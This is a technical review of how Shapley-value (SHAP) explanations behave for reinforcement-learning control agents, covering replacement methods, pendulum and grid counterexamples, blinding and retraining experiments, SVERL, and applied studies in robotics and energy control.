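The sum of the SHAP values has to move in the same direction as the action, but a single SHAP value can move in the opposite direction. When a1 falls from 0.2 to −0.2, for example, the SHAP value of x2 rises from −0.4 to 0.4, because x2 opposes x1.

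Plotting the SHAP value against the feature helps distinguish a change in the feature from a change in how the agent uses it. For x2 and a2, both states lie on a straight line with a slope of 5, so the jump comes entirely from the change in x2. If the same value of x2 had very different SHAP values at different steps, its contribution would also depend on the other features, and a jump could mean that the agent was responding to x2 differently.

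## How absent observations are filled in, and what that does to the result

Every SHAP value depends on what the network receives in place of an absent feature. KernelSHAP draws replacement values from the background data, but there are other options.

A fixed placeholder such as zero is a poor choice. For the walker, a joint angle of zero is an ordinary posture, and Beechey and colleagues point out that an agent can't be expected to treat a placeholder as missing information unless it was trained to. Retraining without the feature, as Shi and colleagues do, produces a different agent. The remaining option is to average the action over many replacement values, which can be chosen in two main ways.

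### Marginal and conditional replacements

The marginal version draws replacements from the background data without regard to the features that are present. Let x_S be the real values of the features in coalition S, and let X_R be the values that a random background state has for the remaining features. The payout is

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ],

where f is the policy's action and E is the average over the background data. All the replacements come from the same background state, so they fit each other but may not fit the features that are present. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, a 2022 review, notes that this is a milder assumption than drawing every absent feature separately, which would treat all of them as independent.

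The conditional version averages only over states in which the present features have their real values:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ].

The marginal and conditional versions give the same result if the features are independent. Many papers call the marginal version "interventional" or "off-manifold", and the conditional version "observational" or "on-manifold".

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional formula, but KernelSHAP approximates it with the marginal one, which is much easier to compute. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) notes that researchers who apply the SHAP package directly to an agent therefore assume, usually without saying so, that the agent's features are independent.

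### A pendulum at no angle

The agent in Gymnasium's Pendulum task observes the cosine and sine of the pendulum's angle and its rate of rotation. When the pendulum is upright, the cosine is 1 and the sine is 0. When it is horizontal on one side, the cosine is 0 and the sine is 1. The squares of the cosine and sine add up to 1 at every angle.

If the pendulum is horizontal and SHAP treats the sine as absent, a replacement from an upright state gives the network a cosine of 0 and a sine of 0, which no angle produces. Replacing the cosine instead makes both values 1, which is also impossible. The agent never saw such inputs in training, so it was never trained to respond sensibly to them.

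That response can decide which feature gets the credit. Leave out the rate of rotation and compare two policies:

- Policy 1: torque = −sine
- Policy 2: torque = −sine + (cosine² + sine² − 1)

The bracketed term is zero at every real angle, so the two agents always act identically. Suppose the background data consist of one upright state, where the torque is 0, and one horizontal state, where it is −1. The average torque is then −0.5, so in the horizontal state SHAP divides a difference of −1 − (−0.5) = −0.5 among the inputs.

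For policy 1, the cosine has no effect and the entire attribution goes to the sine. Policy 2 gives a torque of −1 for the impossible input where both numbers are 0, and a torque of 0 for the one where both are 1. The average torque is −1 with only the cosine present and −0.5 with only the sine present. Adding the cosine lowers the average by 0.5 whether it is added first or second, and adding the sine changes nothing.

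| | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal, policy 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Marginal, policy 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional, either policy | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Nobody watching the two agents could tell them apart, but their marginal SHAP values are completely different.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem for a feature that is the product of two others. It also cites Slack and colleagues, who exploited the problem. Their models discriminated illegally in realistic cases but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP generates, so the explanations made them look fair.

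A simple fix for the pendulum is to treat the cosine and sine as a single player, the angle, and always replace them together. Few of the walker's features constrain each other that strictly. A knee angle from one phase of the stride can physically occur with a foot speed from another, but the agent may never have encountered that combination.

### Credit for a feature the policy ignores

The conditional version of SHAP gives the same explanation for both pendulum policies because it uses only real states. It gives the cosine half the credit even though policy 1 ignores it, because in this background data the sine can be worked out from the cosine.

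*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives the simplest case. Two features are always both 0 or both 1, and a function outputs the first. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average. The conditional version gives each feature 0.25, while the marginal version gives the first feature all 0.5 and the second nothing.

The agent with the formula a1 = 0.6x1 − 0.2x2 visits only the states (1, 2, −1) and (−1, −2, 1), so any one feature is enough to identify the state. In the first state, the conditional version therefore divides the action of 0.2 equally, about 0.067 per feature, whereas the marginal values are 0.6, −0.4 and 0. The conditional values give x3 credit for an action it doesn't affect and hide that x2's contribution partly offsets x1's.

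How misleading either version is depends on the states the agent visits. If the pendulum's angles were spread evenly around the full circle, the conditional version would correctly give all the credit to the sine, because a cosine of 0 could then mean that the pendulum is horizontal on either side. The marginal version would still give half of policy 2's credit to the cosine.

Conditional values also depend on how many times the same information appears in the feature list. In the sickness score (0 with neither symptom, 5 with one, 2 with both), fever and cough each got a Shapley value of 1. Listing cough twice doesn't change the patient or the score, and knowing either entry reveals the other. But fever's value drops from 1 to −1/3 and each cough entry gets 7/6, by a formula that Kumar and colleagues derive for such duplicates.

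The greatest practical obstacle is estimating the conditional distributions, because each of the walker's 131,072 coalitions has its own. With continuous features, hardly any two recorded states share exactly the same joint angle, so researchers can't simply select matching states. They need a second model of how the features occur together, and its errors affect the explanation. Beechey and colleagues give the conditional formula for continuous actions but no worked example, because estimating these distributions was beyond the scope of their work.

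### What the network uses or what the features reveal

Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is right in principle, not just a convenient approximation. They reason that a program's inputs cause its output, however the things those inputs measure are related. To find the effect of one input, one sets it to a value and leaves the others as they would have been, which is what the marginal formula does. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) calls the conditional approach "fundamentally flawed" for correlated features because it treats correlation as causation.

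Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional version for agents. They accept that only the marginal version guarantees a value of zero for an unused feature, but consider this guarantee of little use because a trained network tends to use every feature at least slightly. They think a change in action can't be interpreted if it comes from feeding the policy an undefined state. Qian and colleagues adopt the conditional formula for the same reason.

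*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the purpose. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends marginal values for debugging a model and conditional values for measuring how much a feature helps to predict its output. This seems the most sensible position. An engineer who wants to know how the pendulum's controller would react to a broken cosine sensor should use marginal replacements, because a broken sensor can send the network an impossible combination of readings. Someone who wants to know which measurements would let an observer predict the torque should use conditional ones.

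*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) attempts to combine the two approaches. It sets features by intervention but restricts the evaluation to combinations that resemble real data.

### How much background data SHAP needs

Engelhardt and colleagues used marginal replacements and tested how many background states they needed. They recorded ten episodes for each of their six tasks, which gave 10,000 states for each MuJoCo robot and about 1,700 for the lander. They then reduced these to between 1 and 1,000 background points, either by drawing states at random or by clustering similar states and keeping only the centres, as ORCAID does.

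They computed SHAP values with each background set for the same 1,000 states from other episodes, and repeated every run five times. They then divided each SHAP value by the standard deviation of its action dimension and measured the typical difference (the root mean squared error) from the values computed with 1,000 background points.

With random sampling, the error fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of points, so using four times as many points roughly halved it. Clustering gave smaller errors on every task. The table shows errors calculated from the fitted curves.

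| Task | 5 random states | 5 cluster centres | 100 random states | 100 cluster centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLanderContinuous | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.046 | 0.012 |
| Swimmer | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.024 | 0.003 |
| Hopper | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.048 | 0.014 |
| Walker2d | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.048 | 0.019 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.024 | 0.011 |
| Ant | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.030 | 0.017 |

An error of 0.20 means that a SHAP value is typically off by a fifth of the standard deviation of the torque.

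A payout is an average, so when it is estimated from random draws, its error depends on how much the draws vary and how many there are, not directly on the number of features. So few points can therefore be enough even for robots with up to 27 features, a result that surprised Engelhardt and colleagues. With random sampling, the ant's errors are smaller than the lander's.

The researchers considered an error tolerable if it was below the standard deviation of the SHAP values. Five background points were enough to bring the error well below that threshold on all six tasks. This is a loose standard for ranking features, because the error is pooled over all features and action dimensions. An error that is small compared with the largest SHAP values can still swap the ranks of two minor features. Averaging over more states may not help, because every state shares the same background points and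 a bias in them affects all the results.

Fewer background points also mean less computation. For the larger robots, explaining 1,000 states took hours of processing time. Clustering added only tens of seconds, so Engelhardt and colleagues recommend it over sampling. But a cluster centre is an average of states and may not be a possible state itself. For example, averaging the upright and horizontal positions of the pendulum gives a cosine and sine of 0.5 each, which fits no angle.

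The experiment measures how closely a small SHAP run agrees with a larger one. It doesn't test whether the larger run explains the agent correctly. More background data would make the SHAP values for each of the two pendulum policies more precise, but the values would still differ between the policies, even though the two always act alike.

### A robot arm and a lever

A third version of SHAP takes into account that some features cause others. A causal Shapley value uses the payout

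v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ],

where "do" means setting the features in S by intervention and letting everything they influence adjust. If an arm's joints are set to new angles, the distance from its gripper to a lever changes with them. The joints then get credit for their direct effect on the action and for their indirect effect through the distance. Marginal values include only the direct effect. They are the special case in which no feature influences another.

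A causal approach requires someone to specify which features cause which. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) notes that the marginal approach of Janzing and colleagues doesn't need this knowledge, because it measures only how the inputs affect the program.

In *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021) compared the two kinds of Shapley value on an agent that uses a robot arm to move a lever to a target angle. They trained the agent in simulation, then ran it on the real arm. The agent observes eight features: three joint angles, the opening of the gripper, the horizontal and vertical distances to the lever, the lever's angle and the target angle. Its four action dimensions move the three joints and open or close the gripper.

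The researchers arranged the features in a causal order:

1. the target angle
2. the three joint angles
3. the gripper opening and the two distances
4. the lever's angle

The software couldn't represent the robot exactly. The target angle had to be given a place in the order of features, even though it influences none of the others. The order also implies that the joints affect the gripper's opening, which isn't necessarily true.

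They recorded 15 episodes on the real arm and picked three moments to explain: pushing the lever, grasping it and pulling it. The other episodes supplied the background data. KernelSHAP generally gave more credit to the two distances, and the causal version gave more to the joint angles. During the pull, KernelSHAP gave the distances over half of the credit for three of the four actions. The two methods gave the lever and target angles similar values during the push.

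Remman and colleagues conclude that the causal explanations can fit human intuition better, since an agent needs the joints' positions to control them. But the shift towards the joints is largely what one would expect from placing them earlier in the order, so it is weak evidence that the method revealed something new about the agent. At the moment of grasping, the causal version gave the lever's angle the least credit overall, while KernelSHAP gave it the most. They call this curious, because the arm needs the lever's position to grasp it, and suggest that some of the lever's credit likely went to features above it in the order.

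The study compares charts by eye for three chosen moments and has no independent measure of which explanation is right. It does show that, on a real robot, the choice of version can change the ranking of features even though the agent and its actions stay the same.

### Misleading scores without any correlation

Better replacements can't answer every objection to SHAP. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the first feature is 1, the output is 1 whatever the second is. If the first is 0, the output is −0.5 when the second is 0 and 1.5 when the second is 1.

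When both features are 1, the first alone guarantees the output, so one would expect it to get all the credit. The payouts are:

| Features present | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| First | 1 |
| Second | 1.25 |
| Both | 1 |

The first feature raises the average by 0.25 if it joins first and lowers it by 0.25 if it joins second, so its SHAP value is 0 and the second feature gets the whole 0.25. The marginal and conditional versions agree here because the features are independent. Létoffé and colleagues construct a function without jumps that has the same problem, so the problem isn't limited to trees or discrete outputs.

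One reply is that the calculation is correct but serves a different purpose. SHAP explains why the output is 0.25 above its average, while Létoffé and colleagues ask which features are enough to guarantee that output. Someone who takes a SHAP value of zero to mean that the feature didn't matter will still be misled.

These examples are also artificial. *The Explanation Game* (2025), which makes the same criticism, describes choosing a tree's outputs to force the SHAP values of the influential features to zero. This proves that such cases exist, but not that they are common in trained agents.

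The objection is also weaker when importance is averaged over states, although averaging doesn't correct the explanation of a single action. In the example, the average absolute SHAP values over all four states are 0.25 for the first feature and 0.5 for the second, so the first no longer looks irrelevant.

Létoffé and colleagues quote one defence of SHAP based on its record of discoveries in science and business and on the more than 34,000 citations Lundberg and Lee's paper had received by May 2025. They reply that popularity doesn't establish rigour, which is fair, since a widely used method can still give misleading values in a particular state.

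Their solution keeps the Shapley formula but changes the value given to each coalition of features. The value is 1 if fixing those features guarantees the same output, within a chosen tolerance, and 0 otherwise. In the example, the first feature gets a score of 1 and the second gets 0. In tests on 11 datasets, the new scores often ranked features very differently from SHAP. The average overlap between the rankings ranged from 0 to 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. All of the tests used classifiers, which sort examples into categories, rather than agents that output torques.

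The new scores may give little information about such agents. If each of the walker's 17 features can change a torque by more than the tolerance, only fixing all 17 guarantees that the torque stays within it. Every feature then gets the same score, 1/17, even if one can change the torque far more than the others.

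## Whether the features SHAP ranks highest are those the agent's success depends on

Even an undisputed SHAP value measures only how much a feature affects the agent's action. A robot's designer usually also wants to know which features keep the robot walking. The features with the largest effect on the action may not be the ones that keep it walking, because a large change in a torque may be harmless while a small one causes a fall.

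### A sensor for gusts of wind

Suppose a walking robot has one torque and two features. The stride feature alternates between 1 and −1. The gust feature is 1 during a gust of wind, which happens on 1% of steps, and 0 otherwise. The policy is

torque = 0.5 × stride + 0.5 × gust.

For a linear policy like this, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times its value minus its average, with the subtraction done first. The stride feature averages 0, so its SHAP value is either 0.5 or −0.5. The gust feature averages 0.01, so its SHAP value is 0.495 during a gust and −0.005 the rest of the time. The average absolute SHAP value is 0.5 for the stride and about 0.01 for the gust, so a bar chart would show the stride as about 50 times as important.

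Now suppose the robot earns 1 point per step for staying upright and 1 for moving forward, over at most 1,000 steps. Without the stride feature, it stands still but braces against gusts, and earns 1,000 points instead of 2,000. If it loses the gust feature instead, the first gust knocks it over after about 100 steps on average, and it earns about 200. The robot's score therefore depends most on the gust feature, which has the tiny bar.

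Averaging is part of the problem, because the gust feature's SHAP value is large at the moment of a gust. But even then, the two features have almost equal SHAP values, although only one of them prevents a fall.

A feature can also determine an agent's action without affecting its return. The sign at the first junction determined which way the car turned but made no difference to its return, because both routes were equally long. *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point about agents that act on images. It argues that an explanation designed to match an agent's actions explains the neural network rather than the agent, because different actions can earn the same reward and the same action can earn different rewards.

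### Running the agent with one feature hidden

Engelhardt and colleagues tested on their six tasks how closely the two kinds of importance agree. They computed each feature's aggregated SHAP importance from 1,000 states, using 1,000 background points. Then they ran the agent for 100 episodes with one feature fixed at its average over the 1,000 states, a procedure called blinding, and repeated this for every feature. For the walker, this takes 1,700 episodes.

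If SHAP importance predicts which features the agent needs, blinding the agent to an important feature should leave it with little return. A correlation close to −1 between importance and remaining return is therefore a good result for SHAP. The last column shows the share of the variation in remaining return that a straight-line fit accounts for.

| Task | Features | Correlation | Variation accounted for |
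|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | −0.909 | 83% |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | −0.829 | 69% |
| Walker2d | 17 | −0.687 | 47% |
| Ant | 27 | −0.557 | 31% |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | −0.530 | 28% |
| Hopper | 11 | −0.036 | 0.1% |

On every task except Hopper, the correlation is unlikely to be a coincidence. Engelhardt and colleagues conclude that SHAP is valuable for agents with several continuous actions, but they advise caution in reading the importances. On the larger robots, many features with low importance affect the agent's return more than features with high importance do.

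A feature's SHAP importance should correlate somewhat with the return lost when the agent is blinded to that feature. For a linear policy, blinding the agent to a feature by fixing it at its average changes the torque by exactly the size of that feature's SHAP value. The aggregated importance is then the average torque error, in standard deviations, that blinding causes in the states the agent normally visits. So the experiment largely tests whether larger torque errors reduce return more. They usually do, but SHAP rankings are misleading when a small or rare error is enough to ruin an episode.

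Recordings of the blinded agents fit this explanation. Engelhardt and colleagues watched episodes in which hiding a low-importance feature had left the agent with little return. In all of them, the robot fell over or the episode ended early because a feature left its permitted range.

Engelhardt and colleagues suggest that surprising failures are more likely in unstable tasks such as Hopper than in stable ones such as Swimmer, which cannot fall. This fits those two tasks but not every task in the table. The lander has the second strongest correlation even though it can crash, and the half-cheetah has the second weakest even though its episodes never end early. They also mention SHAP's poor handling of interactions between features as a possible cause, and leave the question to future research.

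### Why every feature matters to Hopper

Hiding any one of Hopper's 11 features caused almost the same drastic loss of return. The correlation is missing because no ranking can predict the remaining return when it hardly varies between features. The agent may still need a feature whose SHAP bar is short, but this result doesn't show that SHAP puts Hopper's features in the wrong order.

A gentler test, such as adding a little noise to one feature at a time, might better show which features matter most to the agent. Engelhardt and colleagues instead asked whether the task itself requires all 11 features. They trained a new agent for each feature, with that feature set to zero throughout training and testing.

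The new agents did much better than the blinded one. None matched the full agent's return of about 3,660, but eight of the 11 reached roughly 3,000 or more. The other three each lacked one feature: the torso angle, the thigh angle, or the foot's rate of rotation. Most features are therefore useful but not essential for hopping. The original agent fails without them because it learned to rely on them and cannot adapt.

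The original agent's SHAP importances don't predict how well the new agents perform either (the correlation is 0.205). Engelhardt and colleagues point out that there is no reason to expect them to, since each new agent has its own policy.

### Two kinds of episode in Swimmer

An average over 100 episodes can also obscure the effect of blinding. For most of Swimmer's features, hiding the feature leads to similar returns in every episode. But when Engelhardt and colleagues hid the angle of the front tip, the episodes split into two groups, one very successful and one very unsuccessful.

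To swim, the agent has to turn the rear joint to the opposite side from the front tip. Without the tip's angle, it still observes how fast the tip is rotating, but this speed is zero at both ends of each swing, so the agent in effect has to guess which side the tip is on. It swims well if it guesses correctly and stops completely if it doesn't.

The average return then mainly reflects how often the guess is right. If half the episodes scored 350 and half scored 0, the average would be 175, even though the swimmer never moves at half speed.

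### Features that back each other up

Engelhardt and colleagues also warn against using the results to remove features one after another. Hiding several features together often destroys an agent's performance, even when hiding each one alone has little effect.

An agent may succeed with either of two features hidden but fail with both hidden because the features contain overlapping information. Suppose a robot has two sensors for the same tilt and corrects its balance using their average. Hiding one sensor halves the correction, which may still be enough to keep the robot upright, but hiding both removes the correction and the robot falls. This can also happen without overlap if the robot can tolerate the torque error from one missing feature but not the combined error from two.

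Blinding one feature at a time would therefore make both tilt sensors look unimportant. Shapley values can avoid this if they are computed for the return rather than the action. Suppose the robot earns 1,000 points with either sensor or both, and 100 with neither. A sensor raises the return by 900 points if it is added first and by nothing if it is added second, so each sensor's Shapley value is the average, 450.

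Dividing the return among the features also corrects the ranking in the gust example. A robot that sees neither feature stands still until the first gust and earns about 100 points. With this score as the baseline, the gust feature gets a Shapley value of 1,350 and the stride feature gets 550.

Engelhardt and colleagues mention the return as an alternative payout but do not use it because it requires more computation. Running 100 episodes for each of the walker's 131,072 coalitions would take about 13 million episodes.

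### Is blinding a fair test?

Fixing a feature at its average creates the same kind of unfamiliar state as KernelSHAP's replacements. For example, a hopper may receive its average torso height while its joint angles show it crouching to land. If it then falls, we can't tell from the lost return whether it needed the true height or the network responded badly to a combination absent from its training.

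Blinding and KernelSHAP can also agree because of a weakness they share. Of the two pendulum policies that always act alike, KernelSHAP credited the cosine in only one, because of how that policy responds to impossible inputs. Blinding would give the same result, because fixing the cosine at its average changes that policy's torque but has no effect on the other policy, which ignores the cosine. This shared weakness may explain part of the correlation in the table.

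Retraining avoids this problem because the new agent learns without the missing feature. According to *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), researchers testing explanations of image classifiers first removed the highest-scoring pixels and measured the effect on the output. Later they also retrained the network on the altered images, a method known as remove-and-retrain. But retraining measures how much the task requires a feature, not how much an existing agent relies on it.

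Blinding shows an engineer what happens if a sensor gets stuck at its average reading, but it is a poor test of whether the agent needs the information from that sensor.

### Dividing the return instead of the action

Beechey and colleagues developed a framework called SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning) in 2023 and extended it in 2025. In the 2023 paper, they argue that earlier uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning were "incorrect or incomplete".

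The charge of incorrectness applies mainly to using SHAP values for the agent's estimated return to explain its behaviour or performance, which is the mistake shown by the tic-tac-toe example. A second counterexample is a small grid where the best move is always north. Knowing the vertical coordinate changes neither the agent's move nor its return, so the coordinate should contribute nothing to performance. But in the lower row the coordinate gets a Shapley value of −0.5 for the estimated return, because it shows that the goal is one step further away.

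Running SHAP on the policy explains the agent's choice but not whether the choice mattered. This limitation applies to Engelhardt and colleagues' importances, which divide up torques. It also applies to newer work, since Qian and colleagues and *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* both use SHAP to divide up the policy's output. The 2025 version treats SHAP on continuous actions as a special case of its own explanation of behaviour, with marginal replacements. On that view, SHAP values for a torque are legitimate as long as they are not read as a measure of success.

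In the 2025 version, Beechey and colleagues call the three payouts from the road-sign example behaviour, outcome and prediction. The agent has to act on limited information when the payout is an outcome, but when it is a prediction, the agent still sees everything and only the estimate of the return uses limited information.

The outcome payout has a local and a global form. In the local form, the agent has limited information only in the state being explained, and acts as usual everywhere else. In the global form, which resembles blinding, it has limited information in every state.

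### A grid with five cells

One of their examples shows how a feature's influence on an agent's behaviour can differ from its influence on the outcome. The features are the agent's two coordinates. The agent starts in cell 1 or cell 2, with equal probability. From cell 1 it should move east to cell 2, then north through cells 3 and 4 to the goal. A good agent never visits the fifth cell. The agent loses 1 point for each move, including blocked moves that leave it where it is, and earns 10 for reaching the goal, so the best return from cell 1 is 6.

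If the agent in cell 1 can't see its coordinates, it acts as it does on average across the cells it visits. One in seven of its visits is to cell 1, so it moves east with probability 1/7 and otherwise tries to move north, which is blocked. The vertical coordinate narrows its position to cell 1 or 2, and the horizontal coordinate shows that it is in cell 1.

| Visible features | Probability of moving east | Average number of tries | Expected return |
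|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/7 | 7 | 0 |
| Vertical coordinate | 1/3 | 3 | 4 |
| Horizontal coordinate | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The horizontal coordinate has a Shapley value of 4 for the return, and the vertical coordinate has 2. Their values for the probability of moving east are 0.76 and 0.10. The horizontal coordinate therefore gets eight times as much credit as the vertical one for the action, but only twice as much for the return. A seemingly small increase in the probability of moving east, from 1/7 to 1/3, saves four of the six wasted moves.

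In cell 2, the vertical coordinate lowers the expected return, with a Shapley value of −0.17, compared with 0.33 for the horizontal coordinate. Given only the vertical coordinate, the agent is more likely to act as if it were in cell 1 and try to move east, which is pointless in cell 2. When the agent has limited information in every cell, the global contributions are 1.43 for the horizontal coordinate and 0.64 for the vertical one.

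### Continuous actions

For an agent that sets a torque, Beechey and colleagues explain behaviour with the conditional payout v(C) = E[ μ(S) | S_C = s_C ], where μ is the agent's mean action, C is the set of visible features and s is the state being explained. They prove that no other rule using only the features in C predicts the agent's mean action with a lower mean squared error. To explain the outcome, they would have the agent choose actions around this average in state s and act as usual elsewhere. They sketch this extension but leave the details to future work.

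An outcome explanation would suit agents that set many torques, because an episode has one return regardless of the number of torques. Explaining the walker would take 17 Shapley values per state instead of 102, and nobody would have to decide how to weight the torques against each other.

But the definition could work badly for continuous actions. Suppose a hidden feature shows whether an obstacle is to the left or right, and the agent steers at 1 or −1 to avoid it. The partly informed agent steers at the average, 0. If the obstacle also blocks the middle of the path, this agent hits it every time, while an agent that chose between 1 and −1 at random would avoid it half the time. The feature would then get too much credit.

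The local form is also less useful for a walking robot than for the grid agent. The grid agent can be stuck in cell 1 for several moves, so limited information there substantially reduces its return. A walker almost never returns to exactly the same 17-number state, so hiding a feature in one state would affect a single step of 0.008 seconds and, in most states, hardly change the return. The global form is more useful for such a robot but requires far more computation.

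### Learning the Shapley values with neural networks

FastSVERL, the method by which Beechey and Şimşek predict Shapley values with a neural network, is meant to reduce this computation. To explain an outcome, it trains three networks:

1. The first predicts the agent's action probabilities from a state in which some features are hidden.
2. The second predicts the return from the state being explained if the agent follows the first network there and its own policy elsewhere.
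3. The third predicts the Shapley values from these returns.

The first network receives an out-of-range value in place of each hidden feature. Unlike the agent, it learns during training what these placeholders mean. States that differ only in their hidden features give the network the same input, so its best prediction is the average of the agent's action probabilities over those states. That average is the conditional payout, so the method doesn't need a separate model of how the features occur together.

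Beechey and Şimşek tested the method mainly on Mastermind, a game in which the agent guesses a hidden code and gets clues about how many letters are correct. Each guess adds its letters and two clues to the list of features.

| Code length, guesses, letters to choose from | Features | States | Exact values available for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 53 | Behaviour, outcome, prediction |
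| 3, 3, 3 | 15 | Over 100,000 | Behaviour, prediction |
| 4, 4, 3 | 24 | At least 43 million | None |
| 4, 5, 3 | 30 | At least 3.5 billion | None |
| 4, 6, 3 | 36 | At least 280 billion | None |

On the smallest version, the mean squared error of all three networks fell below 0.01. This is a fairly loose standard for probabilities, because it allows a typical error of up to 0.1. Errors also accumulated along the chain, so the Shapley values were less accurate when they came from approximate payouts than from exact ones.

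On the three largest versions, the researchers could check only whether training converged. For explanations of behaviour, the first network converged after 1.1 to 1.3 million updates and the second, which predicts Shapley values, after 0.7 to 0.8 million, with no clear increase as the game grew. But a network can converge to wrong values, particularly if it is trained on another network's inaccurate outputs. For explanations of outcomes, there is also no proof that the second network converges, a general problem with deep reinforcement learning.

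One explanation from the largest version looks sensible. The agent had made four guesses, and guesses 2 to 4 were enough to show that the code contained one B and three Cs. SHAP assigned most of the credit for the agent's next move to these three guesses and almost none to the first guess or the unused rows. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the researchers judged it by eye.

A separate test on grids with different numbers of dimensions measured how much training was needed to reach a fixed error. Grids with more states needed more training, but adding features without adding states had little effect, unlike in exact calculation.

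Beechey and Şimşek also found a way to explain behaviour without training the first network. They drew one random state that matched the visible features and used the agent's action probability there as a rough payout. On the smallest Mastermind game, this halved the total training and was as accurate as using exact payouts. It would be harder to use on the walker, because its recorded states rarely match exactly on any feature.

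### What SVERL still can't explain

In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) assess SVERL while proposing a way to explain recurring patterns in an agent's behaviour. They put the limit for exact calculation at about 20 features, and note that the 2023 paper tested the method only on small problems with exact solutions, not on neural network policies. FastSVERL partly overcomes these limits. It works on agents with neural networks and handles up to 36 features, but it introduces approximation errors.

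The walker's 17 features are within the limit of 20. The main obstacle is its continuous states, which nobody can list in full and average over. Beechey and Şimşek name continuous states as a key challenge because recorded experience covers them only sparsely. They expect FastSVERL to adapt easily to continuous actions, but all of its experiments used discrete ones. SVERL therefore has no results for the kind of robot that Engelhardt and colleagues studied, and for now blinding is the more practical check.

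Rachum and colleagues also point out that SVERL can give zero importance to a feature that is central to how the environment works, if knowing it doesn't help the agent choose better actions. This limits SVERL's use for understanding the environment, but zero is the correct measure of how much the agent's success depends on that information.

They propose replacing the return with a measure of any behaviour that interests the user. For a robot, this could be jerkiness, the average squared change in its action from one step to the next. Shapley values would then show which features make the robot's movements jerky, even if the jerkiness doesn't reduce its return. They have not yet implemented this.

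People can also misread correct Shapley values, whichever payout they divide. In their 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues accidentally swapped the values for a simulated taxi's two coordinates, yet still found a plausible reason why one coordinate mattered more. They corrected the mistake in 2025 and used it to warn against explaining a Shapley value by only a few of the coalitions it averages over. Neither they nor Beechey and Şimşek have tested whether SVERL helps people understand an agent.

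## The main published uses compared

Most researchers who apply SHAP to a trained agent accept the values if they fit what an expert would expect, as Beechey and colleagues did with the swapped values for their taxi. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control* (Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering) explains an agent that sets the speed of a car. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (Bezold, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) explains an agent that runs a factory's air compressors. *Explainable deep reinforcement learning for resilient and battery-aware microgrid control* (Nejati Amiri and Guéniat, 2026) explains one that manages a village's electricity.

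The table compares these three with the studies of the robot arm and the six control tasks. It includes the ship-docking agent for contrast, because that agent's explanations come from a linear model tree instead of SHAP.

| Study | Year | Task | Features | Continuous actions | Method | What the reader sees | How the researchers checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liessner and colleagues | 2021 | Car speed | 7 | 1 | SHAP based on DeepLIFT | Each feature along the route, coloured by SHAP value | Against their own expectations |
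| Remman and colleagues | 2021 | Robot arm and lever | 8 | 4 | KernelSHAP and causal SHAP | Charts for three moments | One method against the other, by eye |
| Gjærum and colleagues | 2021 | Ship docking | 9 | 5 | Linear model tree | Each feature's share of each action | By how closely the tree copies the agent |
| Engelhardt and colleagues | 2024 | Lander and five robots | 8 to 27 | 2 to 8 | KernelSHAP | One average per feature, over all actions | By hiding features and measuring the return |
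| Bezold and colleagues | 2025 | Air compressors | 3 to 9 | 1 to 3 | Model-agnostic SHAP | SHAP values for the sum of the actions | Against gradients |
| Nejati Amiri and Guéniat | 2026 | Village microgrid | 30 | 5 | KernelSHAP | A separate plot for each action | Against LIME |

Only Engelhardt and colleagues measured how removing a feature affects the agent's return. The other SHAP studies compare one explanation with another, or with what the researchers already believed.

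### Traffic lights, power grids and factories

In 2019, Rizzo and colleagues applied SHAP to a traffic-signal agent that picks from a fixed list of actions. According to Engelhardt and colleagues, the study used SHAP values to illustrate the agent's decisions at particular time steps. Liessner and colleagues report that this gave some insight into the policy but left problems with overfitting and counterintuitive explanations.

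An unintuitive explanation is more useful to an engineer than one that looks right, provided somebody follows it up. The agent may have learned something odd, or SHAP may have tested it on combinations of traffic that never occur. The engineer can't tell which from the SHAP values alone.

Zhang and colleagues (2022) used SHAP for emergency control of a power system, where a controller has to stop a disturbance from spreading. Saulières also lists a crane, production control, and heating and ventilation among the applications. Pfeiffer and colleagues explained scheduling agents with DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks that passes contributions backwards through the layers instead of running the network on many coalitions. Later studies still follow the routine that these studies established. They compute SHAP values for every state of one or more episodes, plot them, and compare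 the plots with what an expert knows about the task.

### One action drawn along a road

Liessner and colleagues' agent drives a simulated car on a single-lane road with randomly placed speed limits. It observes the car's speed, the car's previous acceleration, the current limit, and the next two limits with their distances, up to 150 metres ahead. It outputs one number from −1 (hardest braking) to 1 (strongest acceleration). The reward penalises straying from the speed limit, using energy, changing acceleration abruptly and speeding.

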